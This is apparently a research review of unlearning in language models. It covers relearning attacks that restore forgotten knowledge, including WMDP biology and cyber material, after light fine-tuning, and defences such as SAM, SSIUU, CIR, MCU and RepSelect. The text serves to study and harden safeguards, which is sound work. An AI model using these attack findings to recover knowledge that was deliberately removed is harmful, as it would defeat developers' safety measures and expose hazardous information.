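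Relevant, well-written replies get higher grades, so some of the recovery may come from a damaged model learning to write about biology again. An experiment on a Harry Potter novel is harder to explain this way. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat until it had memorized an excerpt, unlearned the excerpt with gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about three characters. They gave it the first half of each of 15 passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the book, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after it, and 0.78 after the fine-tuning on general facts. The model couldn't have learned the novel's sentences from general facts about the characters, so it must have retained them through unlearning.

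To find out what makes such recovery possible, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared a set number of times. They unlearned male names until the model never produced the pair. The attacker's text stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". The table shows how often the model nevertheless produced the pair after the attack:

| Times the pair appeared | After 7 steps (%) | After 12 steps (%) | After 17 steps (%) |
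|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 17 | 97 |
| 7 | 8 | 48 | 100 |

Unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the association between them in place. Restoring one name therefore helped restore the other if the association was strong.

The researchers also varied the attacker's text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, English women's names 20% of the time, gibberish 9%, and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also 9%. They conclude that relearning works better with related data. But the Japanese text contained the key name and still worked less well than the women's names, which shared only the language and the list format with the forgotten text.

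### Shared wording

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that relearning depends on shared syntax, meaning the surface form of a sentence. On an earlier benchmark, BLUR, recovery was strongest when the attacker's text was on the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so one pass over a larger set gave the model more training steps. When they allowed every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as on-topic text.

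Their main experiment uses TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. They unlearned ten authors from a Llama-2-7b model and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and date. They compared two sets of attack data:

- The on-topic set asked other questions about the same authors, such as what genre they wrote in.
- The same-form set asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test.

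Similarity here is one minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the on-topic set and 0.45 for the same-form set. After gradient ascent, relearning gave these results:

| Relearning steps | On-topic set: names recovered (%) | Same-form set: names recovered (%) |
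|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 |

The on-topic questions recovered none of the authors' names, even though the questions contained those names. As a control, the researchers ran both attacks on a model trained without the ten authors, and it never produced a correct name. The recovered names must therefore have come from the unlearned model's weights. With only ten authors, each name changes the score by about ten points, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

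The proposed mechanism depends on how the answers begin. Most open with a formula such as "The full name of the author is" and end with the name. Unlearning lowers the probability of every token in the answer, but it suppresses the formula most because the formula recurs across examples. A model that can't produce the formula doesn't reach the name. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed about 90% of the answers correctly. Training on other authors' names restores the same formula, which makes the forgotten names accessible again.

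Their remedy, syntactic diversification, uses GPT-4o to rewrite each question in a different form before unlearning, so that the effects of unlearning aren't concentrated on a single question template. After 50 unlearning steps, the same-form attack recovered nothing. Supplying the opening words recovered 30% of names after 25 unlearning steps and none later. The average score on the retain set was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions, partly because forgetting took fewer steps. However, the attack data kept the original question format, and an attack that also varied the wording would be a harder test.

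The model had learned the TOFU facts through fine-tuning, so the researchers repeated the comparison on Harry Potter trivia that Llama-2-7b had learned in pretraining. Passages about Harry had little effect, even though they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Questions in the same form about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", led to strong recovery.

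A third experiment, on a biochemistry text from the WMDP forget set, is less convincing. The attack data consisted of the text's sentences with the important terms replaced by unrelated words, and training on them for about 24 steps restored nearly all the forgotten information. The rewritten sentences still named the enzyme and kept phrases from the original, so they shared its topic as well as its syntax. The comparison set consisted of questions about unrelated subjects, which had neither the same topic nor the same syntax.

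Recovery doesn't require matching the syntax of the forget set. Deeb and Roger's attack succeeded with multiple-choice questions after unlearning on plain sentences.

The syntax account is compatible with the spectral one and may be a special case of it. When forget-set questions share most of their words, the shared wording probably accounts for much of the variance in their representations, and so for some of the dominant components. This is an inference, because Yoon and colleagues did not break the representations into components. They did find that the average representation of the forgotten questions was much closer to that of the same-form questions than to that of the on-topic questions, and the same was true of the average loss gradients.

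Varying the wording of the questions would test whether the spectral account explains anything that shared syntax does not. Once the questions no longer share a form, their dominant components should encode what they still have in common, such as the subject. If the spectral account is right, unlearning will change those components instead, and an attack with equally varied questions on the subject should bring back held-out facts. If shared syntax is the main cause of relearning, that attack should mostly fail.

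### Sharp and flat regions of the loss

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) relate relearning to the shape of the forget loss around the unlearned weights. This loss is low when the model fails on the forget set. If a small change in the weights raises it steeply, the weights lie in a sharp region and a few steps of fine-tuning can undo the unlearning, whereas the same change has little effect in a flat region. Fan and colleagues found a sharp loss surface around models unlearned with NPO.

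A one-weight example shows how much curvature can matter. Let the forget loss be $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 if $\lambda$ is 100, but by only 0.005 if $\lambda$ is 1.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat regions by training against the worst small disturbance of the weights:

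$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\boldsymbol{\delta}).$$

The disturbance $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ stands in for a relearning attack, and $\rho$ limits its size. Solving the inner problem exactly would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it at each training step:

1. It computes the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of the forget loss at the current weights.
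2. It moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along $\mathbf{g}$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. It computes the gradient again at the displaced weights.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates them with this second gradient.

To first order, the second gradient is

$$\mathbf{g}+\rho\,\frac{\mathbf{H}\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|},$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the forget loss. The extra term steers training away from places where the loss is steep and strongly curved.

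Fan and colleagues attacked models with 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set. They measured unlearning effectiveness, which on WMDP is one minus accuracy, so a higher score means that the model stays unlearned:

| Samples used in the attack | NPO | NPO with SAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

With 20 samples, the SAM model is still fairly close to the 0.75 expected from guessing. With 60, it has lost most of that protection, and the methods differ less. This is expected because SAM defends against small disturbances to the weights, and an attacker can move them further than $\rho$.

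Fan and colleagues report that other ways of smoothing the loss also help, which suggests that smoothness itself matters. But some of SAM's advantage could come from stronger forgetting rather than from a flatter loss around the final weights. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* argues theoretically that SAM can maintain a model's performance with less signal from the retain set, which lets training put more weight on forgetting.

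Two unlearned models can also differ greatly in what they reveal even when the loss is smooth along a path between them. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) often found paths through weight space between separately unlearned models along which forgetting and retention stay steady. Along one such path, between two RMU models unlearned on news articles, the forget and retain scores hardly changed, while a measure of privacy leakage moved across its range from −100 to +100. This doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues, because smoothness along a path is different from flatness around a point.

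The sharpness and spectral explanations both concern curvature, but they imply different edits. On the spectral account, a developer should confine the change to directions in which the attacker's loss curves little. SAM allows change in any direction, as long as the final position is flat. A SAM-trained model could therefore have nearly all its change in the dominant components, as Xiao and colleagues show in an illustrative diagram. They also found that SAM's benefits were inconsistent across settings.

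Comparing two equally flat models, one changed mainly along dominant components and the other along minor ones, would distinguish the flatness account from the spectral one. If flatness determines how quickly a model relearns, the two should relearn at about the same rate. If the spectral account is right, the model changed along minor components should take longer to relearn.

### How long relearning takes

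Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, connect curvature to the duration of an attack. Their measure adds up the model's remaining error over the whole course of relearning:

$$\text{delay}=\int_0^{\infty}\big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta^*)\big]\,dt.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps of relearning, and $\theta^*$ is the model at the end. The delay is large if the error starts high or falls slowly. For a convex loss, which has a single bowl shape, and gradient descent with a suitable step size, they prove that

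$$\text{delay}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_u)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big).$$

The second factor is how much unlearning raised the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the forget set. The condition number $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$ is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. When it is high, a step small enough to be stable in the direction of largest curvature makes slow progress in the direction of smallest curvature.

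This is an upper limit, so a high condition number allows slow relearning but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a loss has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and unlearning raises the loss by 2. The condition number is 100 and the limit is 200. The delay is 2 if the whole change lies along the steep direction, where one step of size 1 reverses it, and about 100 if the change lies along the shallow direction. The condition number and the rise in loss are the same in both cases, so the difference in delay comes from the direction of the change.

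In this example, the convergence-delay account can't predict how fast a model will relearn without the spectral account or something like it. A drawback of shallow directions is that the weights must move ten times as far along them to raise the loss by the same amount. Unlearning also couldn't raise the condition number here, because the curvature is the same at all weights.

Tran and Woo assume instead that the condition number falls during training, so untrained weights should have a higher one. Their method uses gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, and mixes in a small amount of fresh random weights at every step. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on classification and generation tasks.

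The theorem is hard to apply to language models because their losses aren't convex. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, which makes the ratio infinite or meaningless. Slow relearning also doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because the model's weights can still hold it.

### Neurons that suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, propose that unlearning leaves the neurons that produce an answer largely intact and creates opposition to them. They treat each number in a layer's representation as a neuron and estimate its influence on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

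$$A=h\cdot\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's value. A positive result means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it works against it. Two edits can have the same overall effect in different ways, as in this invented example:

| Model | Supporting influence | Opposing influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| After erasing the answer | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
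| After suppressing it | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues compared these influences before and after unlearning in a Llama-3.2 model with three billion weights. They used FaithUn, a dataset of facts about celebrities that the model already knew. For most unlearning methods, the opposing influence grew more than the supporting influence fell. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

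Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty whenever a training step changes the influence of neurons that oppose the answer. This leaves the optimizer to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening its support. They built it on gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and tested it with two kinds of attack. One fine-tuned the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on other forgotten facts. The other used 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Accuracy on the forgotten facts was 0% before every attack, and afterwards it was:

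| Model | Method | 10% of forget set (%) | 30% of forget set (%) | Unrelated instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Gradient difference | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | NPO | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | SSIUU | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

The comparison with gradient difference is the most informative because SSIUU differs from it only by the penalty. The improvement is large on Llama and smaller but consistent on Qwen. SSIUU beats NPO on Llama by only about four or five points. Several percentages match small fractions, such as 1 in 21 for 4.8%, so the test groups may have been too small for this difference to be reliable. The remaining recovery doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge survived, since a model can sometimes guess a celebrity's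 nationality from other facts.

Suppression could help explain sharpness, because a balance between two large influences is easier to upset than one between two small ones. In the invented example, if fine-tuning weakens all opposing influence by a fifth, the suppressed model's total rises from 0 to 0.12, while the erased model's rises only to 0.02. This link is an inference, since no measurement here connects the two accounts.

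The suppression and spectral accounts can also both be true, because many opposing neurons could together push a representation along a dominant component. But they imply different edits. SSIUU limits changes that add opposition, regardless of their direction, so a model unlearned with it could still have changed mostly along dominant components. Computing the change ratio for SSIUU models would test this. If they resist relearning even though their changes are concentrated in the dominant components, avoiding those components isn't necessary for robustness.

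Researchers could test this more directly, without fine-tuning, by returning the opposing neurons to their original values and checking whether the answers come back. Separately, they could restore only the dominant components, leaving everything else as it was after unlearning. If suppression by particular neurons is the cause, restoring those neurons should recover more answers than restoring the dominant components, for the same amount of change.

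## Methods that direct unlearning at minor components

If the spectral account is right, a developer can make unlearning last by changing a model mainly along its minor components. CIR, MCU and RepSelect all take this approach, but they intervene at different points in the calculation of a weight update.

Take a single weight matrix $W$, which turns a token's input $\mathbf{a}$ into an output $\mathbf{h}=W\mathbf{a}$. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the output gradient (the gradient of the loss at $\mathbf{h}$), the weight gradient is

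$$G=\sum_t \mathbf{g}_t\mathbf{a}_t^\top,$$

and an ordinary training step changes $W$ by $-\eta G$. MCU changes the loss, and with it $\mathbf{g}$. CIR can keep any loss but filters every $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ before multiplying them. RepSelect filters $G$ after the sum.

### Filtering inputs and gradients

CIR came out of a study of how unlearning one fact disturbs others. Sondej and Yang computed the update that would make Llama-3.2-1B forget that the capital of France is Paris, and measured how closely its direction matched the updates for other sentences:

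| Sentence | Match with the Paris update (%) |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84 |
| The Paris fact in German | 54 |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48 |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16 |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4 |
| Facts such as "Water contains hydrogen" | 7–10 |

A different fact in the same English wording shares most of the update, but the same fact in Portuguese shares almost none of it. This fits Yoon and colleagues' view that standard unlearning acts largely on wording. The two English sentences about capitals produce nearly the same inputs at a middle layer and fairly similar output gradients, so the products of inputs and gradients are also similar.

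Sondej and Yang tried to protect the Madrid fact by leaving unchanged the individual weights it depends on. They chose which weights to protect using a third fact (Rome is the capital of Italy). This didn't prevent all the damage, because the weights that mattered for Rome were not exactly those that mattered for Madrid. But the damage lay along whole rows and columns of the matrix, as one would expect when each update is a product of two vectors. Masking whole rows and columns instead of single weights reduced the damage to the Madrid fact, relative to the forgetting of a paraphrased Paris fact, from 33% to 5%.

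A row or column corresponds to one number in $\mathbf{g}$ or $\mathbf{a}$, and a single number usually helps to encode several unrelated features. CIR therefore removes directions instead of single numbers:

1. It runs the forget set forwards and backwards through the model, and stores the inputs and output gradients of each MLP matrix. The first pass changes no weights.
2. At the end of the pass, it computes the average and the leading principal components of the stored inputs, and does the same for the gradients.
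3. On the next pass, it removes the average direction from every new input and gradient, and then the leading components. Sondej and Yang chose 24 components for inputs and 36 for gradients.
4. It multiplies the filtered vectors to form the update and applies it. A step on retain-set text can follow.
5. It recomputes the components after every pass, because they drift as the weights change.

Suppose an input is (10, 1) and an output gradient is (6, 2). The first number in each lies along a dominant direction. The ordinary update multiplies each number in the gradient by each number in the input, giving 60, 6, 20 and 2. Filtering changes the vectors to (0, 1) and (0, 2), so every entry in the update becomes zero except the last, which is still 2. Sondej and Yang rescale each update to a fixed length, so the filter changes the update's direction without making the training steps smaller.

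CIR is paired with MLP Breaking, an unlearning loss applied to fairly early layers (6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32). The later layers aren't needed to compute this loss, which saves a good deal of time. The loss also skips the marker that starts every text, because changing that marker's representation would disturb harmless text too.

CIR treats whatever is common in the forget set as irrelevant to what should be unlearned. This suits isolated facts, but Sondej and Yang point out that it may not suit tendencies such as deceptiveness. The representations behind a tendency may be common across the training texts, and the filter would then protect what the developer wants to remove.

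The filter also works on different vectors from those in Xiao and colleagues' main measurements. It removes the leading directions of a matrix's inputs and output gradients, but not those of its outputs, so a filtered update can still move the outputs along their dominant components. This may be why Xiao and colleagues found CIR's changes concentrated in those components.

### Changing the loss

MCU works on the representations that the loss depends on. Before unlearning starts, the method collects them from the original model at every token of the forget set. It uses hidden states for RMU and MLP outputs for MLP Breaking. It then computes their average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and the top $K-1$ components of the centred vectors, using a randomized algorithm that finds only the leading ones. With $\mathbf{v}_0=\boldsymbol{\mu}/\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|$, the method removes all $K$ directions from a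 representation:

$$P\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{v}_0^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_0-(\mathbf{v}_1^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_1-\cdots-(\mathbf{v}_{K-1}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_{K-1}.$$

Here $P$ is the removal matrix. $K$, which includes the average, is 32 for the cyber and Years questions and 8 for biology.

For example, in three dimensions with $K=2$, suppose the average direction is $\mathbf{v}_0=(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the first component is $\mathbf{v}_1=(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, and the representation is $\mathbf{h}=(5, 10, 2)$. The dot products of $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{v}_0$ and $\mathbf{v}_1$ are 11 and −2, so the formula subtracts (6.6, 8.8, 0) and (−1.6, 1.2, 0), leaving (0, 0, 2).

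The two modified losses are the originals with this projection inserted. The method still sums over tokens and averages over the forget set, so only the term for a single token changes. For a token whose representation was $\mathbf{h}_o$ in the original model and is now $\mathbf{h}$, the new terms are

$$\ell_{\text{RMU-MCU}}=\|P\mathbf{h}-c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2,$$

$$\ell_{\text{MLP-MCU}}=\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\langle P\mathbf{h},\,P\mathbf{h}_o\rangle}{\|P\mathbf{h}_o\|^2}\right).$$

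The second loss rewards quite different changes from ordinary MLP Breaking. If the original output was (5, 10, 2), three possible new outputs give these losses:

| New output | MLP Breaking | MLP Breaking with MCU |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 10, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.03 | 1 |
| (5, 10, 0) | 0.97 | 0 |

The ordinary MLP Breaking loss is close to its minimum once the dominant part is removed, even if the minor part is intact. With MCU, the loss reaches zero only when the original minor part is completely removed, and the dominant part can remain unchanged.

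To find the gradient of each loss, assume that the projection is exact, which means that $P^\top=P$ and $P^2=P$. A small change $d\mathbf{h}$ in the representation changes its projection by $P\,d\mathbf{h}$, so for one token the RMU loss changes by

$$2\,\langle P\mathbf{h}-c\,\mathbf{u},\,P\,d\mathbf{h}\rangle=2\,\langle P(P\mathbf{h}-c\,\mathbf{u}),\,d\mathbf{h}\rangle,$$

and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\ell_{\text{RMU-MCU}}}{\partial\mathbf{h}}=2\,(P\mathbf{h}-c\,P\mathbf{u}).$$

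Every term in the full chain-rule gradient has a $P$ in front, so the whole gradient lies in the minor directions. This is slightly stronger than the result Xiao and colleagues give. They write the gradient as proportional to $P\mathbf{h}-c\,\mathbf{u}$, without the outer projection, and claim only that the part that depends on the input lies in the minor directions. The part of the target in the removed directions adds a constant to the loss, so it has no effect on training. That part is also small, since 32 out of 4,096 directions hold on average 0.8% of a random vector's squared length.

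The same reasoning for MLP Breaking gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell_{\text{MLP-MCU}}}{\partial\mathbf{h}}=\frac{P\mathbf{h}_o}{\|P\mathbf{h}_o\|^2}$$

as long as the dot product is positive, and zero once it is negative. For the original output (5, 10, 2), this is (0, 0, 0.5), while ordinary MLP Breaking gives (0.04, 0.08, 0.02). The length of the new gradient is $1/\|P\mathbf{h}_o\|$, so tokens with very little minor content to begin with pull hardest on the weights.

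### When the average overlaps with a component

Principal components are perpendicular to one another, but the average may not be perpendicular to them. If it isn't, the printed formula subtracts the overlap twice, so it is not an exact projection.

Keep $\mathbf{v}_0=(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $\mathbf{h}=(5, 10, 2)$, but suppose the first component is $\mathbf{v}_1=(1, 0, 0)$. The removed directions still span the first two axes, so the right answer is still (0, 0, 2):

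| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| MCU's formula as printed | (−6.6, 1.2, 2) |
| CIR's order: average first, then the component | (0, 1.2, 2) |
| Exact projection | (0, 0, 2) |

The printed formula leaves −6.6 along the first component, which is larger in magnitude than the original value of 5. CIR's order works better because it removes the average before taking the second dot product. The result is perpendicular to the component, but removing the component adds back a little of the average direction.

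Orthogonalization solves the problem. Subtracting from $\mathbf{v}_1$ its part along $\mathbf{v}_0$ leaves (0.64, −0.48, 0), and rescaling this to length one gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), the component from the first example. The formula is then exact.

The size of the error depends on the angle between the two directions, which here have a cosine of 0.6. With a cosine of 0.06, the printed formula would leave only about −0.6 along the first component. In a real model, the average could be nearly perpendicular to the leading components or closely aligned with one of them. An inexact projection also undermines the gradient derivation, because $P^2$ no longer equals $P$ and some of the gradient falls along dominant directions.

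### Why the weight change is not confined

Even an exact projection restricts only the gradient at the representation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the weight changes that training computes from this gradient need not stay within the minor directions.

The restriction mostly holds for the last matrix in an MLP, because a plain gradient step on one token moves the outputs for other tokens along $\mathbf{g}$, which lies in the minor directions. But the size of each movement depends on how much the two tokens' inputs have in common, and MCU doesn't filter the inputs. The outputs for ordinary text will therefore also move if its inputs share the same dominant directions. CIR removes those shared input directions, so combining the two methods can be useful.

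Weights further back can break the restriction. Let $W$ now be the last matrix and $\mathbf{z}$ its input, which earlier weights produce. A step on those weights moves $\mathbf{z}$ roughly along $-W^\top\mathbf{g}$, and the output therefore moves along $-WW^\top\mathbf{g}$. Take a dominant first axis, a minor second axis, and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{g}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad WW^\top\mathbf{g}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

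The gradient lies entirely along the minor axis, but the step moves the output equally far along the minor and dominant axes. The theory behind MCU excludes this case by assuming a uniform kernel, under which a representation always moves along the gradient.

Other parts of training further weaken the restriction to minor components. MCU does not project the gradient of the retain loss. An optimizer such as Adam also rescales each weight's update separately, which changes the direction of the overall update. For example, if the dominant direction is (0.6, 0.8), the minor gradient (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to it. Adam's first step keeps roughly only the signs, (1, −1), which has a component of −0.2 along the dominant direction. Finally, MCU computes its directions once, from the original model, so they may no longer be dominant late in a long run.

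When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR, the change in representations shifted towards later components, although the loss does not guarantee this.

### A single damped update

RepSelect grew out of CIR. Sondej and colleagues first described it as collapsing the principal components of inputs and output gradients before each update, much as CIR does. In the current version by Sondej and colleagues, the directions come from the weight gradient itself and the model changes only once:

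1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, with the ordinary next-token loss.
2. With the adapter switched on, run through the forget set again and add up the gradient-ascent gradient for each original MLP matrix. Change nothing yet.
3. Discard the adapter.
4. Find the 512 strongest directions of each accumulated gradient $G$, on its input side and on its output side.
5. Damp $G$ along those directions, on both sides.
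6. Subtract a multiple of the result from the weights.

The method uses a LoRA adapter because a model may not show unwanted behaviour by default. If an abusive tendency is dormant when the method computes the gradient, the update will act on whatever the model is representing instead. A pass of LoRA training brings the behaviour out. For sycophancy, it lowers Llama-3.1-8B's loss on the forget set from 2.05 to 1.33. In effect, the method computes its update on a model that an attacker has already begun to fine-tune. The adapter adds little for hazardous knowledge, which models usually show without it.

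The adapter's rank has little effect on the 50 leading gradient directions. Changing it from 8 to 2 or 32 leaves an overlap of 88% to 92%, about the same as changing the random seed. The learning rate matters more, because tripling it made the adapter's training diverge and reduced the overlap to between 2% and 5%.

For the damping, a singular value decomposition writes $G$ as a sum of paired input and output directions, each with a strength $\lambda_i$. Along each of the top $k=512$ input directions $\mathbf{v}_i$, Sondej and colleagues shrink an input $\mathbf{a}$ in proportion to the direction's strength. The damped input $\mathbf{a}'$ has the positions

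$$\langle\mathbf{a}',\mathbf{v}_i\rangle=\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\,\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{v}_i\rangle\qquad(i=1,\dots,k),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the weakest of the $k$ strengths. Take $k=3$, with strengths of 100, 10 and 1, and an input whose positions along those directions are 50, 20 and 3. The formula multiplies them by 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which leaves 0.5, 2 and 3. Directions outside the top $k$ stay as they are.

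The method never has to filter individual tokens. If $C_a$ and $C_g$ are the matrices that damp inputs and output gradients, then

$$\sum_t (C_g\mathbf{g}_t)(C_a\mathbf{a}_t)^\top=C_g\,G\,C_a,$$

so damping the finished sum gives the same result as damping every vector along the way. This spares the method from storing all the inputs and gradients, as CIR must.

Damping both sides has a stronger effect than the formula suggests. The directions come from $G$ itself, so both operations shrink the same strengths:

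| Direction | Strength in $G$ | After damping one side | After damping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 (last of the top $k$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (outside the top $k$) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Damping one side makes the top directions equally strong, while damping both reverses their order, so the strongest direction in $G$ becomes the weakest of the group. The update is then largest around the cut-off, at about the 512th direction, and tapers off on either side, including toward the very weakest directions.

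The loss is plain gradient ascent, which is known to diverge over many steps. A single step avoids this because its gradient comes entirely from the model before unlearning. When Sondej and colleagues tried several passes, they had to switch to an NPO loss to keep training stable. A developer can also rescale a single stored update to any strength without repeating the other steps, increasing it until the damage to the model's performance on ordinary text reaches a chosen limit.

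### Taking the directions from the retain set

Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different version from the one they used in their main experiments. It takes the directions from the weight gradient on the retain set and divides by the squared singular values. The update it damps still comes from the forget set.

The rationale is a constrained optimization. Suppose an update of size $x_i$ along direction $i$ produces forgetting of $f_ix_i$ and damage to retained knowledge of $\tfrac12 p_ix_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the variance of the retain data along that direction. To get the most forgetting for a fixed amount of damage, one sets

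$$x_i\propto\frac{f_i}{p_i},$$

which means dividing each direction by its variance. For a whole matrix, with an approximate curvature that treats inputs and output gradients separately, the best update is

$$\Delta W\;\propto\;\Sigma_g^{-1}\,G\,\Sigma_a^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances of inputs and output gradients on the retain set.

Consider two directions that offer equal forgetting, $f_1=f_2=1$, with retain variances of 100 and 1. If all the updates do the same damage, the forgetting they achieve is:

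| Update | Relative sizes | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 1 : 1 | 0.20 |
| Divide by the square root of the variance | 0.1 : 1 | 0.78 |
| Divide by the variance | 0.01 : 1 | 1.01 |

The singular values enter as stand-ins for the variances. If $G_r$ is the retain-set gradient, its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of

$$G_r^\top G_r=\sum_{s,t}\langle\mathbf{g}_s,\mathbf{g}_t\rangle\,\mathbf{a}_s\mathbf{a}_t^\top.$$

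If the output gradients of different tokens were perpendicular and equal in length, only the terms with $s=t$ would remain. The sum would then be proportional to the uncentred covariance of the inputs. Dividing by the variance therefore means dividing by the squared singular value. This is an approximation because real gradients are not perpendicular. The method applies it only within the top $k$ directions.

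Using retain-set directions also answers the objection about tendencies that Sondej and Yang raised against CIR. Flattery may be common throughout a forget set of sycophantic replies, so a filter built from that set could protect flattery from unlearning. A retain set of impartial replies to the same prompts contains little flattery, so its leading directions are less likely to include it.

However, this optimization does not account for an attacker. It finds how to forget as much as possible for a given amount of damage, but does not predict how long the forgetting will last. That depends on whether the attacker's training is strongest along the same directions as the retain data. According to the curvature account, the directions to avoid are those of the attacker's data, which usually resemble the forget set more closely.

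The two modifications should also be used together, because Sondej and colleagues found that, with plain singular values, forget-set directions tended to work better. They compared these versions without the adapter, so the full recommended method has less direct support than the version in their main results.

### Data and cost

| | CIR | MCU | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decomposes | MLP inputs and output gradients | MLP outputs or hidden states | Weight gradients |
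| Text that supplies the directions | Forget set | Forget set | Forget set; retain set in the recommended version |
| When it finds them | After every pass | Once, before unlearning | Once |
| Number of directions | 24 for inputs, 36 for gradients | 8 or 32, including the average | 512 |
| Treatment | Removes them | Removes them | Damps them |
| Weight updates | Many | Many | One |

None of the methods estimates the minor components directly. Each finds the leading directions, which a small forget set is usually enough to estimate, and works with what remains. Removing directions makes the result depend on the cut-off, since the last one removed disappears completely and the next stays untouched. Damping them avoids this jump, because the last of RepSelect's 512 directions keeps its full strength. RepSelect also does not need to treat the average separately, because its gradients are not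 centred and a large average input therefore appears among the strong directions.

CIR can run without retain training, but with worse results. MCU's experiments always include a retain loss. RepSelect's main version does not train on retain data, and the recommended version uses that data only to find directions. All three still need some ordinary text to detect when the damage has become too great.

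CIR took 251 seconds to unlearn 112 biology facts on one data-centre GPU, or about 2.2 seconds per fact, and used up to 48 gigabytes of RAM for the stored vectors. A RepSelect run takes between 5 and 20 minutes. In the tests of its damping step, the relearning attack that followed took most of the running time. RepSelect has to hold a gradient as large as the MLP weights in memory, and Sondej and colleagues used a GPU with 96 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-8B.

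MCU adds one decomposition before training and a projection at every step, neither of which takes much compute. The larger drawback is slower forgetting. Xiao and colleagues compared runs that reached nearly the same forget accuracy and found that adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR raised the number of steps from 96 to 208 on the cyber questions and from 154 to 231 on the biology questions.

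## Attackers who know the method, and other ways knowledge returns

Unlearning that avoids the dominant components holds up fairly well against ordinary fine-tuning. When Xiao and colleagues combined MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, fine-tuning on T brought accuracy on the cyber questions to only 31.6%, compared with 57.0% when the unlearning had been done by gradient ascent. But someone who has the weights can choose a different attack. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier defences. Defences therefore also need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed by people who know how the defence works.

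### Matching the original model's activations

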